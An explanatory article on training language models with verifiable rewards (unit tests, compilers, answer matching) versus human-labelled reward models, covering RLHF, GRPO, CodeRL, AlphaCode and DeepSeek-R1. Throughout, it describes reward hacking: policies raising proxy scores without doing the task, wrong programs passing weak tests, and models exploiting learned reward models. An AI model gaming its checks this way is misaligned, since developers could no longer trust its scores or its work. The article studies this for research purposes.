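# Verifiable rewards and the need for human-labelled reward models in training language models

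## What a reward model does and what a program can check instead

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after a much longer stage in which the model learns only to predict text. At first the reward came mainly from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human judgements of answers. Since late 2024, after a few years of smaller experiments, a growing share has come from programs, such as a test suite that runs the model's code or a script that compares its answer to a maths problem with the known solution. These rewards are usually called verifiable rewards. Whether they remove the need for people to score a model's work is several questions, and separating them requires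 understanding what the reward does.

### From prompt to update

A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict text. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this training gives every token (a word or part of a word) the same weight, whatever its quality. A base model can therefore continue a text plausibly without favouring the answers people would prefer.

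Reinforcement learning adds that preference in a loop. A developer gives the model, called the policy in this role, a prompt such as a question. The policy writes a complete answer, called a rollout. Something then scores the rollout, and the score is the reward. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights a little, so that the tokens of high-scoring rollouts become more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less probable, and the loop repeats. The policy gets no example answer to copy, so it has to produce a good rollout before the reward can reinforce it.

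The loop works the same way wherever the score comes from.

### Scores learned from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so it uses a rater's time efficiently. OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, for which it collected no human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained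 this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

People cannot read every rollout of a long training run, so they judge a limited number of answers once, and a reward model extrapolates from those judgements to the rest.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model then assumes:

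P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. For each pair a person has judged, training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is stronger.

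Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. A score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. A high rank doesn't mean that an answer is right, either. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

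### Cost, disagreement and reward hacking

Comparisons are expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw away much of the early batches. The data also becomes less useful as the model changes, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one.

Human preference labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper (2020), found average agreement of 73%, ranging from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 85%. The researchers themselves agreed no more than 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, but about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, so at least some of the disagreement did not come from fixed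 differences in taste. A reward model trained on such labels inherits their noise. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time, close to the limit set by the raters' own disagreement.

The more serious trouble is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. A learned score invites it, because the network only approximates the judgements behind it and the policy trains against the approximation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Asking people again at every stage would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models, and then they optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy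 score kept climbing. The gold score climbed for a while and then fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and past that point further training does harm. OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT included a penalty on this divergence as a guard. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and bought no better gold score for a given distance travelled.

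More labelling helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the gain therefore requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Their experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters, so the results reflect more consistent ratings than any real workforce would give.

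### Scores that a program computes

Some tasks need none of this. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives two examples. In the first, the policy must find the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box, and a script extracts the number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. In the second, the policy must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and a program runs the code to check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The maths check needs a ground-truth answer in advance, but the code check accepts any solution that passes the tests and needs no reference program.

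The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI. It kept the RLHF set-up but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The team assembled about 30,000 prompts: school-level word problems, competition maths, and instructions with checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition maths. The 70-billion-parameter model already solved 93.5% of the word problems, and its score on them did not change.

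These gains are modest, and Tulu 3 did not fully dispense with the reward model. Its policy had already been trained on preference data. The auxiliary network that estimates expected reward worked best when the team initialised it from a reward model, although adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward only made results noisier. Lambert, who worked on the project, considers models robust to over-optimisation on maths and code. Tulu 3's own runs, in which the reward covered only maths, give a reason for some caution, because the policy's average score over a broad set of tests dropped when the team let it drift far from its starting point.

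### GRPO and a group of four

To use a reward, the algorithm has to know whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. The algorithm behind InstructGPT, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets the expectation from a separate value network, usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and measures each against the others:

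advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, a negative one less likely.

Suppose the policy tries the prime-number question four times and only the first attempt ends in 77. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The deviations from the mean are 0.75 once and −0.25 three times. Their squares average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the correct rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer; if three of the four had been right, each correct one would have received only +0.58. The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026)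 mentions. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which would otherwise also be zero.) A policy that solves a task one time in ten will produce such a group about two times in three. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding that step raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 42 to 50. However, finding a mixed group can take many attempts. If p is the chance of success, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that collecting at least one success and one failure takes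 an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts, which is 3 at even odds and about 100 when the policy succeeds one time in a hundred. Verifiable rewards therefore depend partly on a supply of tasks at the right difficulty, which someone or something has to provide.

GRPO can use rewards from any source. DeepSeekMath used it with scores from a learned reward model, and only later systems, including DeepSeek-R1, made rule-based rewards the standard choice for GRPO. It also cannot detect scoring mistakes. If the script in the example above had accepted a wrong answer, a false positive, that answer would have received the same +1.73. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive corrections for false positives and for correct answers that the verifier rejects. Their corrections treat both as random errors with given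 rates, an assumption that fits the mistakes of an unreliable answer parser better than a loophole that the policy learns to exploit more and more.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that verifiable rewards have made human feedback unnecessary may mean any of the following:

1. Human-labelled reward models are unnecessary.
2. All human scoring is unnecessary.
3. All human input is unnecessary.

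Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself support a stronger one. A training run that takes its reward from unit tests needs no human-labelled reward model, but its developers may still grade a sample of outputs by hand to check the tests, in which case humans are still scoring outputs. A run can also drop human labels and keep the reward model. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use judgements from other AI models, or a reward model trained by someone else, which may itself have been trained on human labels.

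A result on competition maths doesn't show that human-labelled reward models are unnecessary for other tasks. Contractors classed about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's early customers as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, which an automatic metric handles easily. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. Reasoning models trained mainly on verifiable rewards still go through a good deal of RLHF.

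For the claim about all human input, one has to look at every place where people can enter:

- Writing tasks. DAPO's 17,000 maths problems came from the web and from official competition pages, through scraping and manual annotation.
- Writing answers or tests. A maths check needs a solution, and a code check needs tests. Machines can take over some of this: *CodeMidas* (2026) trained coding agents with GRPO on synthesised tests, with no reward model.
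- Grading outputs, as InstructGPT's contractors did.
- Writing rubrics, the lists of criteria by which a judge grades an answer. The instructions that OpenAI gave its contractors, with pages on how to rank for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, did much the same job for human judges.
- Auditing the verifier. While building *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, its developers attacked their own verifiers with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. Even a formal program verifier may want a check above it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) raised its score on DafnyBench, a set of tasks in verified programming, from 66.1% to 93.5% with a reward in which an integrity audit overrules the verifier.
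- Writing the text behind the base model, trillions of tokens of it, mostly by people who had no such use in mind.

Grading outputs is the only item in the list that is human scoring in the strict sense. A method can remove it and still rely on people for everything else in the list.

### Experience against prejudgement

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the boldest case for replacing human scoring. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement for strong models and cannot contain theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet. They also argue that an expert who grades a proposed experiment before anyone has run it is grading what they expect to happen. A policy trained on such grades gets no credit for a strategy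 that the expert undervalues, so it is limited by the expert's understanding. They propose grounded rewards instead, which come from the consequences of an action, such as an exam result, a resting heart rate or the measured strength of a material. Silver has since made the same case in a talk that Physics World reported, where he objected that giving a machine what people already know leaves open how it could learn to solve problems for itself.

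In Silver and Sutton's terms, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was good supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who grades the recipe does not. Some verifiable rewards are also not grounded. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent trained to match human experts' answers may inherit their errors. An answer key from 300 years ago, for example, would have rewarded Newtonian physics. Comparing a policy's answer with a human solution carries this risk in a way that running its code does not.

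They also leave more room for human input than their slogan suggests. They acknowledge that a single fixed signal such as heart rate would not make an assistant that users can steer. So they sketch a neural network that selects and combines signals according to a user's stated goal ("improve my fitness") and that developers could fine-tune on the user's reported satisfaction. This network is a reward model with human feedback, though it needs only a little feedback, given after the fact. The essay therefore argues for much less human scoring. It offers more argument than evidence, and its evidence comes from games, simulators and mathematics, where the signal is unusually clean.

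*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) takes the opposing view that every verifier is a proxy for what a person wanted, so an output can pass the check without being what the person wanted. For example, a function that returns n when n is below 2, and 55 for everything else, passes all three of Lambert's Fibonacci tests. The sample answer in his chapter also passes. It is correct but so slow that fib(50) would take about 40 billion function calls, and none of the tests measures speed. Someone could add tests for both faults, but would first have to notice that they were missing. Grounded signals have the same weakness, since a tutor rewarded for exam results may teach to the exam and neglect the language.

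Both sides agree that the check is meant to capture what a person wants. They disagree about how much human attention it takes to keep it that way as the policy gets better at passing the check. The amount probably varies a great deal with the task. A proof checker may need very little once the theorem is stated correctly, whereas the tests for a large piece of software may need attention throughout training.

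## Compilers and unit tests as rewards for short programs

Researchers were training language models on the results of compilers and tests well before anyone used the term "verifiable rewards". Short programs suited this method because a computer can compile and run one in moments, and coding websites already held thousands of problems with solutions. The models used from 2022 to 2024 were tiny by current standards, but the systems were simple enough that it is fairly easy to see what each kind of check contributed.

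### Rewarding code that compiles

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it stops with an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used that outcome as a reward. Its system, CompCoder, started from CodeGPT, a version of the early language model GPT-2 with further training on code. The researchers took 50,000 short Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code, and set 5,000 aside for testing. They cut the last 25 tokens off each function, and the model had to write the ending. The reward was +1 if the completed function compiled and −1 if it didn't, minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

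After ordinary fine-tuning, 46.8% of CodeGPT's completions compiled. Reinforcement learning raised this to 76.5%. The full system reached 94.5% by adding a small network that learned from the compiler's results to pick the most promising of five candidate endings. The character-by-character similarity between the model's endings and the original ones stayed at about 64.5 out of 100. The CompCoder team took this as a sign that the model had kept its fluency, but it also means that the endings came no closer to what the programmers had written.

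Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with a different model, CodeT5. Their system, PPOCoder, also rewarded completions whose structure resembled the original code. The compilation rate rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, but the share of endings that matched the original exactly stayed at 42.6%. Since every original function compiled, so did every exact match, which means the share of endings that compiled without matching rose from about 10% to about 55%. Some of these may still have been correct, but the dataset had no tests to check them.

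Compilation is also an easy test to pass. Blank text compiles, so CompCoder counts it as a failure and relies on the drift penalty to discourage similar tricks. In Python, code that uses an undefined variable also compiles, and fails only when it runs. Compilers for stricter languages such as Java catch that error and many others, but no compiler has information about what the function is for. Successful compilation shows that code is well formed, but not whether it runs without crashing, produces the right output or finishes in reasonable time. The reward needs no human label because it doesn't depend on what anyone wanted the program to do.

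### Grading by test results

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one, so the test partly reflects what the code is meant to do. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) set a reward of +1 for passing all the tests, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error. PPOCoder and the later systems RLTF and StepCoder used the same values.

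Suppose the task is to return the sum of the even numbers in a list, and the only test supplies the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and expects 6. Four Python programs would fare as follows:

| Program | Outcome | Reward for compiling alone | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a bracket | Compile error | −1 | −1 |
| Adds to a total it never created | Runtime error | +1 | −0.6 |
| Always returns 0 | Fails the test | +1 | −0.3 |
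| Adds up the even numbers | Passes | +1 | +1 |

A reward based only on compilation is the same for the last program and the one that always returns 0. The graded reward distinguishes them, and its smaller steps below zero give a weak policy a training signal before it can solve any problems. The exact values are a rule of thumb.

CodeRL trained a CodeT5 model with 770 million parameters on APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from coding websites, half of them for training, with about 21 tests each. A single reward for a whole program doesn't show which tokens deserve it, so Le and colleagues added a critic, a second network that predicts which of the four outcomes a program will have. They used the critic's estimates to weight the reward of each token. The critic is a learned scorer, but its labels came from test runs instead of people. On the APPS test problems, training with the critic raised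 pass@1 (the share of problems that a single attempt solves) only from 2.00% to 2.20%, while training without it lowered pass@1 to 1.62%.

Error messages can also be used to decide which parts of a program to penalize. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied an extra penalty to the tokens of a particular line when the message pointed to one, and to the whole program for a time-out or runaway recursion. With CodeT5 on APPS, pass@1 was 1.45%, compared with 1.30% for supervised training alone. The method reduced crashes and compile errors more than it reduced logic errors, as one might expect, since crashes often come with a line number and wrong answers don't.

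RLTF also gave partial credit, equal to −0.3 + 1.3 × (share of tests passed), which can reward incorrect programs. If the example above had two more tests, an empty list and a list of odd numbers, both with an expected sum of 0, the program that always returns 0 would pass two tests out of three and earn about +0.57 from this part of the reward.

The results were more substantial with a stronger starting model. In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct with the graded reward. At first they gave the model most of a reference solution and had it write only the end, then gave it less of the solution as it succeeded. They also excluded from each update any code that the tests never ran. Their dataset, APPS+, held 7,456 problems, about half of them for training. Pass@1 on its test problems rose from 29.2% to 36.1%. Plain reinforcement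 learning with the same reward reached 31.7%, and the team's own runs of PPOCoder and RLTF reached 32.1% and 32.7%.

Imitating the reference solutions helped much less, at 29.8%, and it lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, from 78.0% to 55.5%. StepCoder's model scored 78.7% there. This is good evidence that test rewards can teach something that copying solutions doesn't. The size of the gain is less certain, because APPS+ has only about three tests per problem, and some of the programs counted as correct in the 36.1% may be wrong.

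### Wrong programs that pass

The program that always returns 0 would earn the full reward if every test used a list of odd numbers, just as the function that returned 55 for almost every input passed all three Fibonacci tests.

Even a small leak of this kind adds up. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs and 30% of them are correct. The tests accept all 300 correct programs and 5% of the 700 wrong ones, which is 35. Of the 335 programs that earn the reward, 35 are wrong, or about 10%. In general, if p is the share of correct programs and f the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, then

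wrong share of rewarded programs = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

The same tests do far worse on a harder problem. If only 5% of the programs are correct, almost half of those that pass are wrong. False positives therefore do the most harm on the problems from which the policy has the most to learn, and GRPO makes this worse by giving passing programs a larger advantage when fewer of them pass.

DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a false-positive rate of 62% for its contest problems before the team strengthened the tests. This is the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, so it corresponds to the 10% in the example, not the 5%. The team lowered the rate to 4% by altering existing inputs to create new tests and dropping problems with insufficient tests. One filter required each problem to have at least two different expected outputs, so a program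 that always returns 0 would fail. The team applied this filter only to the evaluation problems, so the false-positive rate for the training problems is probably above 4%. Correct but very slow programs still passed on many problems.

Contest organisers' own tests have gaps too. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an earlier study of 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Random extra inputs showed that at least one accepted solution was wrong for 43.1% of the problems. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong could be much lower, because each problem had almost 580 of them on average.

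Adding tests carelessly creates the opposite error of rejecting correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the solutions listed as correct in CodeContests, AlphaCode's dataset, against the dataset's own tests. Some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. Automatic alteration had produced invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem requires a positive number. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests in the dataset and found only 67.1% of them valid. On more than 4,000 of the roughly 10,000 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. Some of these problems had many right answers but no program to recognise them. A policy can learn almost nothing from a problem whose tests reject nearly all correct programs.

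### Who wrote the problems and tests

None of these systems needed people to grade the policy's programs during training. They used existing human work, some of which needed repair.

| Dataset | Problems | Reference solutions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | Crowd workers, three per problem |
| APPS | Coding websites | Coding websites | Coding websites, about 21 per problem |
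| APPS+ | From APPS | From APPS | From APPS, after checks and repairs by hand |
| CodeContests | Contest websites | Contestants | Mostly automatic alterations of existing tests |
| CodeContests+ | From CodeContests | Contestants | Programs that a language model wrote |

The repairs to APPS show how much human attention a supposedly automatic reward can need. Dou and colleagues found problems with missing inputs, reference solutions that would not run, and expected outputs that disagreed with the solutions. They analysed each problem by hand. Where outputs conflicted, they had to reread the problem statement to decide which was right, and then they corrected the expected output or dropped the problem.

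### Tests written by models

Contest sites publish their problems but usually keep their tests private, so a shortage of tests limits how many problems can be used for training. Attempts to automate test writing go back at least to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), which generated new pairs of descriptions and tests as extra training data.

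In CodeContests+, a language model reads the problem and writes a generator, a program that produces inputs of many sizes, including awkward cases. A second model writes a validator, which checks every input against the limits in the problem statement and sends errors back for correction. A third writes a checker for problems with several right answers. A contestant's correct solution supplies the expected outputs. *AutoCode* (2025) works similarly. It tries every possible small input, adds cases that defeat common shortcuts, and builds inputs large enough to make slow programs time out.

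People also supplied the data used to check the new tests. CodeContests+ ran the tests on 1.72 million contestants' submissions that contest sites had already marked right or wrong. About twice as many problems as before had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Illegal inputs could still get past the automatic checks if the model that wrote the validator overlooked a limit in the problem statement.

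Better tests modestly improved training results. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems, once with the old tests and once with the new ones, and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems. The new tests raised its score from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, designed tests to catch likely mistakes. A language model writes faulty solutions, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then writes inputs that make at least one of these solutions fail. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and a validator removes illegal inputs. After training with these tests, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 68.4%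 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% after training with the tests from CodeContests+. Because some bad tests survive, the reward includes partial credit of at most 0.1, compared with 1.1 for passing every test. The program that always returns 0 would get about 0.07 for passing two tests in three, far less than under RLTF.

This method discards any faulty program that passes all the existing tests, because the pipeline cannot distinguish it from a correct one. The new tests are meant to catch these false positives, but they can do so only indirectly, by targeting mistakes that the old tests had already revealed.

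It is still unclear how much false positives harm training. In the most direct experiment, Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. The larger set also has some faulty tests, and an audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it, under rules that people had set, confirmed about 48% as wrong. Yet on new problems, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher. Before this training, the model already made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common.

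The result is reassuring for small models on easy exercises, but Zhang limits the claim to 400 training steps and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger gains from CodeContests+ and from the tests aimed at faulty programs came with 32-billion-parameter models on harder problems, where, by the arithmetic above, a larger share of the rewarded programs should be wrong. CodeContests+ also fixed tests that rejected correct programs, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

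For larger projects, running the tests can become the bottleneck. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained a model to judge a new unit test without running anything. It predicts whether the test will run, whether it will reach lines that the existing tests miss, and whether it will catch more planted bugs. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69. All of its training labels came from running real tests, so, like CodeRL's critic, it is a reward model that needs no human labels. It would be a rough reward, and as open to reward hacking as any other learned score.

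Even perfect predictions would not show whether a test expects the right output. If code that should add up the even numbers always returns 0, a generated test may record 0 as the expected output. That test runs, reaches the line and catches any planted bug that changes the 0 to a 1, but it would reject the correct program.

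## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, with and without reward models

Most of the experiments on short programs used small models and gained a few points. In January 2025 DeepSeek released two far larger models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning ability came largely from verifiable rewards. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero was trained with rule-based rewards alone and R1 also used two reward models, so comparing them gives some idea of what the reward models added. DeepSeek described the training in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

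### Accuracy and format rules

R1-Zero's reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. For a maths problem, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For a programming problem, it depended on how the code performed on a set of tests. The model earned the format reward by writing its reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

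Suppose four attempts at the prime-number question all use the markers correctly, but only the first ends with the answer 77. If accuracy and format are each worth 1 point, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the format point that all four share, so the advantages are the same as before, +1.73 and −0.58. Once the policy always follows the format, only the accuracy reward affects its training.

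*DeepSeek-R1* lists five kinds of reasoning task: 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify. On multiple-choice questions, answer matching rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. The science questions have four to eight options each, so a random guess would earn the accuracy reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

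For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Silver and Sutton make a similar argument. At each of the 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing about 5.3 million answers in total, far more than people could have graded. DeepSeek estimates the computing cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

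During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem gave 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. The responses grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

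Nobody wrote examples of this behaviour for R1-Zero, but the base model's training text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code. It also included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these deliberately. To test whether such pages explained the result, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The retrained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Reasoning copied from OpenAI's reasoning models therefore can't be the whole explanation. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training adds new ability or brings out ability the base model already has.

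The AIME score could also be too high if the base model's training text included the problems. That text extended to July 2024, several months after the exam. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. The finished R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release, so memorised problems probably account for little of its ability.

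### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek had used a mixture of rewards for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base and released in December 2024. Rules scored responses to maths problems that had fixed answers and programming problems that had tests. A reward model scored the rest. For some questions it compared the response with a reference answer, but for tasks such as creative writing it had only the question and the response.

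DeepSeek used no learned reward model to train R1-Zero, for two reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1*. In the company's experience, policies hack neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

DeepSeek applied this reasoning both to models that score a final answer and to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. When it tried process reward models, it had difficulty defining a step in general reasoning and deciding whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would have been too slow to collect at scale. Process reward models worked well for choosing among finished answers, but in training they led to reward hacking.

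These reasons fit the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the proxy score kept rising after the true score had begun to fall. However, DeepSeek published no run in which a neural reward model replaced the rules on R1-Zero's tasks, so the size of the harm is unknown. It also reports that a language model was a reliable learned scorer when it compared short responses with a known answer. The reference answer may therefore protect against reward hacking as much as avoiding a neural network does. Neither protection is available for tasks without a reference answer.

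### What the rules left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its closing summary gave only the final answer. The reward did not discourage any of this. A solution to the prime-number question that changed language in every sentence would have earned the full reward if it used the markers and gave 77 as its final answer.

Training on reasoning tasks also did little to improve writing and answers to open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, R1-Zero won 24.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0%. On IF-Eval, which uses programs to check whether a model followed explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and its base model scored 58.6%. R1-Zero may therefore have become worse at following instructions as it became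 better at mathematics.

The IF-Eval result shows that a task can be verifiable and still be left out of a model's reward. A program could have rewarded R1-Zero for following such instructions, as Tulu 3's reward did, but no comparable program existed for judging the quality of a story or the usefulness of advice. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports a similar view from a researcher, who considers human preferences a poor fit for reward-based training because they are subjective.

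### From the base model to R1 in four stages

To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. It calls the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

Training for DeepSeek-R1 began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and readable formatting. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on these examples produced Dev1. DeepSeek chose this style mainly for commercial reasons, because users liked reasoning in the first person. The company warns that the style may lead people to trust the model too much, and that the reasoning's vividness mostly reflects DeepSeek's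 engineering choices.

The next stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, produced Dev2. DeepSeek kept the rules from R1-Zero and added a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If each part of the reward is worth up to 1 point, then on an English question a correct solution entirely in English earns 3 points, a correct solution with 30% Chinese words earns 2.7, and a wrong solution entirely in English earns 2. The added reward therefore encourages readable solutions, usually without scoring a wrong answer above a correct one.

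In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing grew steadily worse without the reward for consistent language and stayed under control with it. The reward left maths scores about the same but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning. A program can measure language consistency by counting words, so this human preference does not require a reward model.

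For the third stage, Dev2 generated several solutions to each problem in a large set, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. Rules could not check every answer in this wider set, so for some problems DeepSeek-V3 compared the solution with the reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's own training data. Fine-tuning on the combined set produced Dev3.

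The final stage, another round of reinforcement learning, used rules for reasoning tasks and reward models for general prompts, and produced R1. Wang and colleagues argue that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning more robust. This is plausible, but DeepSeek did not publish a run with the stages in a different order.

### Who labelled the reward models

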